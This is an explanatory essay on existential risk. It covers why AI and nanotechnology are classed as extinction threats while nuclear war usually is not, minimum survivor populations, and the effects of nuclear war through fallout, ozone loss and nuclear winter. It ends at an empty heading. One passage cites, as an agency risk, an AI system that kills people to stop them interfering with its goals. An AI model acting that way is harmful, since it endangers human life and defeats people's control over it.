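# Existential risk as a category: why AI and nanotechnology are classed as extinction threats and nuclear war usually is not

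## What is an existential risk, and who put nuclear war outside the class?

An existential risk, in the narrow sense, is a risk of human extinction. Global catastrophic risks are a much larger and looser class that includes anything that could seriously harm people across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. Researchers who study these risks usually put artificial intelligence (AI) and advanced nanotechnology in the narrow class and leave nuclear war in the larger one. Many people find this odd at first. In July 2008, when speakers at a conference in Oxford reportedly classified the threats this way, the world had about 26,000 nuclear weapons, and the supposedly more dangerous machines did not exist.

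The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, held the conference. Ronald Bailey covered it for the American magazine *Reason*. In his closing dispatch, *The End of Humanity*, he wrote that the presenters on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism "acknowledged that neither constituted existential risks", by which he meant risks of human extinction. He wrote that the next two topics, self-improving AI and nanotechnology, did qualify. The nanotechnology was molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products with machines that place molecules one by one under programmed control.

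This is a reporter's summary, and a thin one. Bailey quoted nobody making the concession and did not say whether it came in a talk or in answer to a question. The sentence about AI and nanotechnology is in his own voice too, and most of the dangers he went on to report from the nanotechnology talk fell short of extinction: first strikes with new weapons, mass unemployment, a world dictatorship. (The institute paid for his travel, as he disclosed, and set no conditions on what he wrote.)

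The programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) lists the presenters. Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works against nuclear weapons, spoke on nuclear war on the Saturday afternoon, and William Potter and Gary Ackerman, who study nuclear terrorism, spoke next. Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke on AI the next morning, followed by Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix on molecular manufacturing. So if Bailey heard correctly, the nuclear specialists themselves gave up the claim that nuclear war is an extinction threat.

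He almost certainly did hear correctly about terrorism. The institute helped run a workshop for policymakers the day after the conference, and *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell 2008) reports that Potter found it implausible there that non-state groups could threaten mankind's extinction by nuclear means in the near term. Anders Sandberg, another of the speakers, called a terrorist's nuclear bomb "a local mess" in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post summing up the week.

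The evidence about war is more mixed. Bailey gave Cirincione's figures for a war that used most of the American and Russian arsenals: 105 to 230 million immediate deaths in the United States and 28 to 56 million in Russia, or roughly 2 to 4 percent of the people then alive. Those deaths alone would not amount to extinction. It would have to come from the aftermath, above all from famine in a nuclear winter, years of global cooling under soot that rises from burning cities into the stratosphere. Cirincione wrote about the danger in stronger terms than Bailey's summary suggests. In the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) he described missile arsenals, even after deep cuts, as a deadly "threat to the survival of mankind". His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which the institute launched on the conference's first evening, opens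 with the thought that "a nuclear cold" might kill the planet. Both phrases are rhetorical, and he supported neither with an argument that everyone would die, but they fit poorly with the idea that he conceded the point.

Other accounts of the week agree with Bailey only in part. Sandberg listed the top existential concerns as biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons, superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task) and "other bangs", his label for extinction events nobody has thought of yet. He put nuclear war under near-term risks, and thought concern about it was returning because of new nuclear winter simulations. In an informal survey, participants also estimated the odds of extinction from nuclear war and other causes. A few days earlier, in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Bailey himself had quoted Bostrom's opening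 remark that the existential risks are all human in origin, and then listed "the biggest risks" as including nuclear war, biotech plagues and nanotechnology arms races. It is impossible to tell whether he meant the biggest existential risks or the biggest risks of any kind.

The introduction to the book comes closest to an official classification. In it, Bostrom and Cirkovic name nuclear war, the misuse of biotechnology, social or economic collapse and "maybe nuclear terrorism" as risks that are already substantial or will be within about a decade. Over a longer period, they expect molecular manufacturing, AI and totalitarianism to become more prominent, and they write that "each of these latter ones is also potentially existential". This seems to imply that nuclear war is not existential, or is much less so, though the editors never state this. They also cannot have used "existential" to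 mean only extinction, because they apply it to totalitarianism, and a world dictatorship would leave billions of people alive.

### Bostrom's grid and the wide definition

Their definition comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which set the terms for the field. Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people could suffer, and by intensity, meaning how badly each would suffer. His scheme has three grades of scope and two of intensity, which makes six kinds of risk.

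| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

Bostrom left probability off the grid because it is a separate dimension. A harm is endurable if its victims can recover from it or find ways to cope. It is terminal if it annihilates them, or cripples them so badly and irreversibly that they lose most of their chance of the life they aspire to. His examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain damage and a lifetime in prison. He extends this idea to the bottom right corner of the grid, where he defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

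In its wide sense, the term covers the risk of extinction and the risk of permanently losing most of what humanity could have become. The test is whether humanity could recover, and the death toll matters only as far as it affects recovery. Bostrom counted a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, among the endurable global risks because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable.

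Bostrom also set a low bar for what counts as a risk. When physicists exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945, there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know it could not have, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because given what people knew at the time there was some subjective probability of disaster, and people have only subjective probabilities to act on. By this standard, nuclear war counts as an existential risk as long as nobody can rule out that it would end humanity. People who reserve the term for events that would probably kill everyone will classify the threats differently, even if they agree with Bostrom on all the facts about bombs and climate.

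### Global catastrophes, and an American law

Bostrom and Cirkovic used examples to show where the larger class begins. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage falls outside it, while an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion falls inside, even if some region of the world escapes. They left the boundary between those figures vague and saw no need for a precise cut-off. In a review of the book, Baum (2009) interpreted the higher figures as the threshold. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom 2006) had set a higher threshold of tens or hundreds of millions of deaths.

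Global catastrophes in this sense have happened many times. The editors' examples include the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China, the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and both world wars. Existential risks are the most severe risks in the class, and no existential catastrophe has ever happened. An all-out nuclear war would immediately kill more than 100 million people, over ten times the 10 million threshold, so it clearly belongs in the larger class. Even the unauthorised launch of twelve missiles from one Russian submarine, which Cirincione describes in his chapter, would kill about seven million Americans.

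American law also uses the narrow sense. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* (2026) explains that in December 2022 Congress enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which gives the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, the job of assessing these risks. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This omits the second part of Bostrom's definition, so it would not cover a permanent world tyranny or a ruined civilisation whose survivors never rebuild it. The Code defines global catastrophic risk separately, to cover events serious enough to harm human civilisation significantly, or set it back, at the global scale.

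The Act defines both terms but doesn't specify which one covers nuclear war. Congress added a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", and listed nuclear war as an example, along with severe pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. The definitions don't separate the catastrophic threats on this list from the existential ones. In an earlier Senate version of the bill, the joint term covered threats that could do great harm to civilisation "or lead to human extinction". The enacted version omits those words and mentions the failure of critical infrastructure, so a threat can now meet the definition of the joint term without any prospect of killing everyone. The Act is good evidence that legislators can use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone, but it provides very little evidence about which threats are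 existential.

### Why the line falls at extinction

The best-known defence of distinguishing between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Bostrom (2013) quotes it at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He took it as obvious that peace was best and extinction worst. He thought most people see the larger gap between peace and the 99 percent war, but he believed the gap between that war and extinction was very much greater.

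Parfit's argument rests on the future that extinction would prevent. By his figures, the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the survivors of the 99 percent war rebuild, nearly all of human history is still to come, whereas extinction would end it near its start. He looks plainly wrong if only deaths count, because in a world of eight billion people the 99 percent war kills 7.92 billion and extinction adds another 80 million.

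Bostrom quantified this by supposing that the Earth can sustain a billion people for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (one part in 10⁸) would then save an expected 100 million lives. He considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

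The calculations assume, as Bostrom says himself, that lives usually have positive value, that these values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, even if the person does not exist yet. A reader who rejects the last premise and cares only about people already alive would compare 7.92 billion deaths with eight billion. Bostrom and Cirkovic grant that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be depends "very sensitively on controversial issues in value theory". Parfit's comparison also assumes that the remaining one percent recover. If they could not, the 99 percent war would itself be an existential catastrophe in the wide sense, and most of the difference he pointed to would disappear.

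A more practical reason for drawing the line does not depend on any view about future people. Societies have learned to manage plagues, wars and industrial accidents by suffering them and then changing how they do things. No one can do that after an extinction, so precautions against it have to work the first time, without a track record to calibrate them. This supports managing such risks differently, but it does not settle how much weight to give them against malaria or ordinary war.

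Parfit used nuclear war as his example of extinction, which is a little awkward for the 2008 classification. He wrote of destroying mankind "as we now can", so he evidently thought nuclear weapons could do it. His argument about value doesn't depend on whether he was right about the weapons.

### Second on Bostrom's list

Bostrom, too, included nuclear war at first. In 2002 he wrote that the build-up of American and Soviet arsenals had created a much greater existential risk than the first atomic test. He also ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might come to a sudden end, which he called "bangs". Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear holocaust second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and it gets shut down. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, an engineered germ fifth, and asteroids and comets tenth. He described the order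 as rough, and more a basis for discussion than a firm assertion.

His case for ranking nuclear war so high rests mostly on what we don't know, and it doesn't identify a mechanism that would kill everyone. He argued that nuclear war counts as an existential risk as long as we can't be sure humanity would survive it. The climatic effects of a large war were poorly understood. Future arms races might produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War, and the world already had about two thousand tons of plutonium, roughly ten times the amount in warheads. If a war destroyed civilisation, the survivors, living in stone-age conditions, might be no more resistant to extinction than any other animal.

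Elsewhere in the same paper he was more optimistic. He gave all-out nuclear war as an example of a disaster that people might survive when he discussed "crunches", in which human life goes on but its potential is permanently thwarted. He wrote that a smaller war, such as a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, would not be an existential risk because it would not permanently destroy or thwart humankind's potential, though it might well be terminal for the cities it hit. Some of the disagreement about how to class nuclear war comes from people picturing wars of very different sizes.

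A threat can rank second on such a list and still be one that humanity would probably survive. Bostrom was ranking the bangs by how likely each was to cause extinction, and that likelihood has two parts:

P(extinction from X) = P(X happens) × P(nobody survives, given X)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that all-out nuclear war has a 20 percent chance of happening this century and a 1 percent chance of leaving no survivors if it does. It then contributes a 0.2 percent chance of extinction. A new technology with a 0.4 percent chance of escaping control, and a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if it did, would contribute the same. The presenters in Oxford, as Reason reported them, seem to have been talking about what a nuclear war would do if it came. Where nuclear war belongs in a ranking of extinction risks is a different question, and people who answer one question often sound as if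 they are contradicting an answer to the other.

By January 2006 Bostrom had become more definite. In a two-page piece for the World Economic Forum, he wrote that current stockpiles were "probably insufficient to cause human extinction" even in an all-out war, though future arms races might lead to much larger ones. He gave no calculation and did not say why his emphasis had changed since 2002. The same view appears later in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its answer on the biggest existential risks begins with synthetic biology, nanotechnology weapons and machine superintelligence. "Nuclear arms races" come afterwards, between races to colonise space and climate change, in a list of things that might also carry significant risk. War with existing nuclear weapons is no longer listed.

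## What would it take to kill every human being?

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A war that killed 99 percent of them, as in Parfit's thought experiment, would leave 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. Each further nine in that percentage cuts the survivors to a tenth, so a war that killed 99.9 percent would leave 8.3 million.

| Share killed | People left |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million |
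| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.999% | 83,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99999% | 830 |

About 99.99999 percent of people would have to die before fewer than 1,000 remained. Each step down the table is probably harder than the one before, because the people still alive tend to be those who lived farthest from the disaster or had the most food stored.

The worst disasters on record fell far short of human extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at 1 to 5 percent of the world's population. He also cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived. A 90 percent loss worldwide would leave 830 million people alive. He writes that extinction is "a very high bar" even for several of the threats he reviews in combination.

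### How few people could recover?

A disaster can cause extinction without killing everyone directly. If only a small group survives, inbreeding and bad luck can wipe it out over the following generations.

Conservation biologists usually start from the "50/500 rule": a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid damage from inbreeding, and at least 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt to future changes. Effective size, which is usually much smaller than a head count, measures how fast a population loses genetic variety by chance. The loss is faster when a few parents have most of the offspring. In an idealised population of N breeding animals with equal chances of becoming parents, the loss is 1/(2N) per generation, or 1 percent for a population of 50 and 0.1 percent for one of 500. Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Effective Population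 Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, mention a breed of nearly 700 horses with an effective size of only about two dozen, mainly because a few stallions fathered so many of the foals.

The ecologist C.J.A. Bradshaw applied the 50/500 rule to an imagined apocalypse in *Why populations can’t be saved by a single breeding pair* (ConservationBytes, 2018). He assumed one effective individual for every five to ten people, which turns 50 into 250 to 500 survivors, and 500 into 2,500 to 5,000. Frankham and colleagues argued for doubling both numbers in *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000* (2014), which would raise the larger requirement to 5,000 to 10,000 people at Bradshaw's ratio.

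Conservationists use the larger number, though, for how big an isolated population must be to stay adaptable indefinitely, which is a stricter standard than avoiding extinction. A band of survivors with an empty continent around it can grow, and it loses genetic diversity more slowly as it does.

A small group can grow into a large population, as happened when people from Asia settled the Americas. Hey (2005), in *On the Number of New World Founders*, estimated from genetic data that the founding group had an effective size of fewer than 80. *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?* (2018) estimated about 230 to 300, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 3,700, and *A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* (2008) estimated 1,000 to 5,400. Even the highest of these figures is the population of a small town.

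Some of the most detailed work on how few people could sustain a population comes from planning voyages to other stars, since a starship's crew could not add people from outside. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compares the published figures, which range from 80 people to 44,000. Much of the gap arises because researchers worried about different things. The anthropologist John Moore modelled births, deaths and the search for mates, and thought 80 to 150 people would be enough, because hunter-gatherer bands of that size have lasted for millennia. But those bands also find mates in neighbouring bands, which a sealed crew could not do. When the astrophysicist Frédéric Marin simulated a crew of 150, only about a third of that number remained after 200 years, and they were inbred.

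In *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) found that a smaller crew of 98 people could last for more than six thousand years if it controlled who had children together and how many they had. They call this a lower limit because the model leaves out mutation and natural selection. Cameron Smith, an anthropologist and a co-author of *World ships*, had earlier estimated 14,000 to 44,000, because he wanted about 10,000 healthy people to reach the destination even if a catastrophe struck on the way. Asked about survivors of an apocalypse on Earth, he told Live Science that populations "in the low hundreds" could probably last for many centuries.

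The amount of work needed to survive can also set a minimum population. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, added up the hours of work needed in an isolated Mars colony and found that 110 people would be just enough to do it. Survivors on Earth would have less work to do, as long as they could still breathe the air and grow food.

Small groups can also die out by chance. Smith and a colleague simulated separate villages that started with 1,000 people each, and within 210 years one village had died out, after a random catastrophe left too few people of the right age and sex to pair up. The survivors' locations matter too. Eight thousand people in one valley would be enough by most of these estimates, but the same number in groups of ten on different islands might not be, unless they could find each other.

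This uncertainty doesn't change the threshold much. Even 44,000 people are only about 0.0005 percent of those alive today, so by the most cautious of these estimates, a disaster would still have to kill more than 99.999 percent of humanity to put the rest in danger.

### From a disaster to the last survivor

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides extinction into three stages. A disaster has to start, grow to global scale, and then kill the last survivors or keep them from recovering. At each stage something usually stops it. People avoid most activities that would cause great harm (prevention), and when harm begins anyway they try to contain it (response). The last defence is resilience, much of which comes from people living all over the planet, some with no outside contact for months at a time and some with several years' food in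 store.

They count growth to global scale as a separate step, so the chance that a given threat causes extinction is a product of three factors:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. A threat is worrying only if none of the three is tiny. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because nobody can do much to stop the damage from spreading worldwide after the impact, so the money should go into deflecting asteroids beforehand or securing food for afterwards. For most of the disasters people fear, the dispute is about e.

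Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, classify threats by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or limit it. In their asteroid example, nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, and dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the global food system. A supervolcano or a nuclear war could ruin it in much the same way, so they suggest that ways of producing food in a years-long winter would help against all three. Their scheme covers disasters that could kill a large part of humanity. It explains well how a threat could reach most people but says less about how it could reach the rest, a question on which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are more useful.

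Together, the two papers suggest five questions to ask about any hazard: does it reach everywhere, how long does it last, does it multiply by itself, does it seek out survivors, and does it stop them from rebuilding?

An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago and probably finished off the dinosaurs, would affect people everywhere because the air would carry its dust around the world. A pandemic reaches only the places where infected people or animals go. To kill everyone directly, it would have to reach disaster shelters, submarines and the villages of isolated peoples, and it would probably need a long incubation period to spread that far before anyone noticed.

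Whether anyone survives depends partly on how long the disaster lasts. If the asteroid's dust stopped crops from growing for one season, people with full storehouses could live on stored food, but a long enough crop failure would exhaust every store. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity might survive such an impact but considers the risk of extinction high, and that others expect some populations to survive.

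A hazard that multiplies by itself can start small. One infection can become a pandemic, whereas an asteroid must bring all its energy with it. But a germ needs hosts, and it runs out of them wherever people keep apart. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7 percent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction.

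Asteroids and germs don't seek out survivors, such as the crew of a submarine. A deliberate enemy could, and it could also predict where people would hide. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an agency risk, giving the example of an AI system that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals.

Survivors of a pandemic would still have fields, tools and libraries to rebuild with. Flood basalts are about the worst natural hazard for rebuilding, because these vast outpourings of lava can go on for hundreds of thousands of years. Geologists link them to several mass extinctions. A hazard could also cause extinction slowly, by holding births below the replacement rate, or by destroying civilisation so thoroughly that people never restore it and a later disaster kills them.

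A hazard could kill everyone even if the answer to some of the five questions is no. An asteroid doesn't multiply or seek people out, but its effects could still reach everyone and last long enough to kill them. Two disasters in quick succession might also cause extinction when neither could alone, if the first used up the food or broke down the cooperation that people needed to survive the second.

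### What 200,000 years of survival can tell us

Humans have lived with asteroids, volcanoes and germs for at least 200,000 years, and this puts a limit on how dangerous such things can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out the limit. If a species faces the same small risk μ of extinction every year, its chance of lasting t years is

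P(survive t years) = e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving the past 200,000 years would have been roughly one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 percent per century.

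Humanity's long survival may be poor evidence that its risk of extinction is low, because only a species that has survived can examine its own record. Suppose a species always needs about 200,000 years to develop science. Then every species that estimates its risk from its record will find 200,000 years of survival, even if nearly all species like it died out earlier, and the record would be worthless as evidence.

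Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that this objection works only if science could not have come early. If the risk of extinction is high and the timing of science is partly luck, most species that develop science before dying out will have done so quickly, and will therefore have a short survival record. In one of their examples, a species typically lasts 1,000 years and would need a million, on average, to start making scientific observations. The rare species that succeed do so after about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years would therefore still be strong evidence against a risk that high. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias never loosens the bounds on extinction risk by more than a factor of two.

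They concede that the reply fails if developing science takes a fixed time regardless of luck, but they find this implausible. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing of such steps can vary greatly. This evidence concerns art and tools, however, and it is hard to picture the first humans developing science within a few thousand years.

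Evidence that depends less on human survival is more convincing. The highest cited estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 1 in 550,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years. The rates implied by these figures are all well below the bound.

The bound also assumes that natural risks have not grown. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Seth Baum has cautioned that it leaves out how old hazards might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. For instance, a new disease can now spread by plane.

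The record of human survival puts almost no limit on the risk from new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so t = 81, and by the same one-in-ten standard the formula rules out only yearly extinction risks above about 1 in 35. For a technology that nobody has built yet, t is zero and the formula rules out nothing. Even a nuclear risk far below 1 in 35 could easily exceed the natural risk, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one such war in a thousand led to extinction, a figure they assume for illustration, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound for all natural causes combined.

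## Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

Nobody knows whether the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction is one in a thousand, one in a million, or zero. The nine countries with nuclear weapons would mostly aim them at one another and at one another's allies, and they have no obvious reason to bomb countries such as Paraguay or Madagascar. To kill everyone, a war would have to cause harm that spreads to people far from any target.

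Since 1942 scientists have worried about four ways nuclear weapons might kill everyone: a nuclear reaction that spreads through the air, radioactive fallout, damage to the ozone layer, and nuclear winter. Scouras (2019) examined all four in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* and concluded that there is "simply no credible scenario" in which nobody is left to repopulate the planet. James Scouras works at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the American military. He is probably right about existing weapons. But he also writes that nobody can yet assess the full consequences of a nuclear war, and that we can at best estimate lower bounds. A lower bound on the damage cannot show that anyone would survive, so his conclusion needs support from research on each mechanism.

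### A reaction that spreads through the air

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb were also the first to ask whether it could end the world. In 1942, three years before the first bomb test, Robert Oppenheimer led a seminar in Berkeley at which Edward Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others discussed whether a bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Nitrogen nuclei can release energy by fusing, but only at enormous temperatures. If a bomb made the air around it hot enough, and the fusing nitrogen heated the next layer of air enough to fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everything that breathes.

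A reaction like this spreads only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, mostly as radiation. Konopinski, Teller and a colleague calculated that an atomic bomb had virtually no chance of starting one. The project's leaders relied on this work when they went ahead with the first test, and the three wrote it up in a Los Alamos report in 1946. Countries have since carried out more than 1,000 further tests, some with hydrogen bombs far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. Of the four mechanisms, only this one would have left no survivors, and it is also the one physicists have ruled out most firmly.

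### Fallout

A nuclear explosion scatters radioactive atoms. Some are fragments of the bomb's uranium or plutonium, and others are ordinary atoms that its neutrons have made radioactive. A bomb that goes off at ground level also throws up a lot of debris, and the heavier particles come down within about a day as local fallout. Finer particles drift around the world and come down later as global fallout. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), people in Melbourne wait for drifting fallout to kill them after it has killed nearly everyone to the north.

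Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 1976 how large the deadly area around an explosion would be. He considered a ground-level explosion with a fission yield of one megaton, which means that splitting atoms releases as much energy as a million tons of TNT. It would spread a lethal level of local fallout over about 1,000 square miles, if 500 rads counts as a lethal dose. The Earth has about 57.5 million square miles of land, so the number of bombs needed to cover all of it is

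57,500,000 ÷ 1,000 = 57,500

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure at 60,000. The RAND Corporation produced it for the American government to assess the threats that Congress listed in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

Today's arsenals fall far short of this. The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. About 9,745 were available for use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. The usable warheads have the combined power of more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). At 15 kilotons per bomb, that is about 2,000 megatons, or an average of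 0.2 megatons per warhead.

| | Yield |
|---|---|
| All usable warheads, January 2026 | about 2,000 megatons, from fission and fusion |
| Lethal local fallout over all land, from Feld's estimate | about 60,000 megatons of fission |
| Lethal average dose from global fallout, by Feld's estimate | over 1,000,000 megatons of fission |

If every usable nuclear warhead exploded at ground level and drew all its energy from fission, lethal local fallout would cover about two million square miles, or 3.5 percent of the world's land. Covering all of it would take about thirty times the yield of the arsenals. The actual area would be smaller, because modern warheads get much of their energy from fusion, which makes far less fallout, and because many would explode in the air. It would shrink further if the deadly zones overlapped. Even in those zones, people in good shelters could survive, since the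 danger is greatest in the first hours and days.

Global fallout reaches everyone but is much more dilute. Willis and colleagues estimated its effect by scaling up from the bomb tests, which by the early 1960s had released 92 megatons' worth of fission products and given people an average dose of 98 millirem. On their scaling, the average dose would reach a lethal 500 rem at about 500,000 megatons, half of Feld's figure. The same method applied to the whole of today's usable arsenal gives

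98 millirem × 2,000 ÷ 92 ≈ 2,100 millirem, or 2.1 rem

This is less than half a percent of the lethal dose. It would cause a great many cancers over the following decades but would not threaten the species. The separate fear that radiation would slowly ruin humanity through genetic mutations faded after biologists in the 1950s showed it was greatly exaggerated.

### The ozone layer

In the mid-1970s analysts at the US National Research Council proposed that a nuclear war could strip away the ozone layer, which shields the ground from most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet (UV) light. A nuclear fireball heats the air enough for nitrogen and oxygen to combine into nitric oxide, which destroys ozone if the fireball carries it up into the stratosphere. Jonathan Schell made the idea famous in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which pictured a world left as "a republic of insects and grass". But Schell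 also wrote that it would be a misrepresentation to say either that extinction was certain or that it could be ruled out.

Newer models also include soot, which heats the stratosphere and speeds up the loss of ozone. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*. In simulations by Bardeen and co-authors (2021), a war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere destroyed about 25 percent of the world's ozone. A war between the United States and Russia that put up 150 million tonnes destroyed about 75 percent at its worst. Yook and co-authors (2025) added the chlorine and bromine that burning cities would release, and found that even a war producing 5 million tonnes of soot would destroy about 40 percent of the world's ozone, and more than 80 percent over the Arctic.

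After the larger war, soot would block much of the UV at first. As it cleared, the damaged ozone layer would let more through. In the tropics the UV index, which measures how quickly sunlight harms skin, would pass 35 between six and ten years after the war. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme. The time it takes to burn is

t = D ÷ I

where D is the UV dose that reddens a person's skin and I is the intensity of the UV. Someone who burns in 20 minutes at an index of 11 would therefore burn in a little over six minutes at 35.

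Xu and colleagues used these simulations to estimate deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. The 5 Tg war caused up to 75,000 extra deaths over the following century. The 150 Tg war reduced deaths by about 17,000 because its soot shaded people for so long. The researchers assumed that people would spend as much time outdoors as before, and they excluded deaths from the war itself and from famine. They also left out all the mainly tropical countries, where the UV index would stay extreme for years. But even a worldwide toll a thousand times the higher figure would be 75 million, or less than 1 percent of the people alive today.

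People can cover their skin or stay indoors at midday, but crops and plankton can't. Xu and colleagues write that nobody has yet quantified the harm to animals and plants. If ozone loss threatened humanity's survival, it would probably do so by further reducing a food supply already cut by nuclear winter.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter has been the main extinction worry about nuclear war since 1983, when Carl Sagan described it in the magazine *Parade*, about a month before he and four colleagues published the research. Congress later ordered a review of the full causal chain, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces it from the explosion to its effect on harvests.

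A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite things kilometres away. The blast wave that follows puts out some fires, but it also wrecks buildings and starts new fires. If there is enough to burn and the weather is right, the fires merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire with a powerful column of hot air rising from it.

How long the smoke stays in the air depends largely on how high this column lifts it. Rain and settling remove smoke from the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within days or weeks. Smoke in the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay for years. Black soot just below the stratosphere can also climb into it, because the soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises.

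Winds then spread the soot around the world, and it absorbs sunlight that would have warmed the ground. The land cools quickly. The oceans cool more slowly but could stay cold for decades after the soot has gone. Rainfall changes within about two weeks. Crops fail from cold, drought and lack of light, even in countries that had no part in the war. Governments may stop exporting food, and people who depend on imports starve.

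Each additional ton of soot blocks less sunlight than the one before. If some amount of soot blocked 30 percent of the sunlight, twice as much would block 51 percent, because the second half could absorb only the light that got past the first. The National Academies committee expects the effect to level off in roughly this way. In the worst cases it reviewed, the light that reaches marine plankton falls by up to half.

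The first models of nuclear winter predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer. Later studies in the 1980s predicted less extreme effects but still found catastrophic cooling. In 2007, researchers used modern climate models and assumed smaller arsenals. They found that an American–Russian war could make the Earth as cold as it was in the coldest part of the last ice age, or colder.

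Xia and co-authors (2022) put the cooling from wars of several sizes into models of crops, livestock and fisheries, and estimated how many people the remaining food could support. As ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, they found that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most of the dead would starve in countries that had not been bombed. The India–Pakistan wars they modelled produced 5 to 47 Tg of soot, with the estimate of two billion deaths applying to the larger ones, and the war between the United States and Russia produced 150 Tg.

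### The dispute over soot

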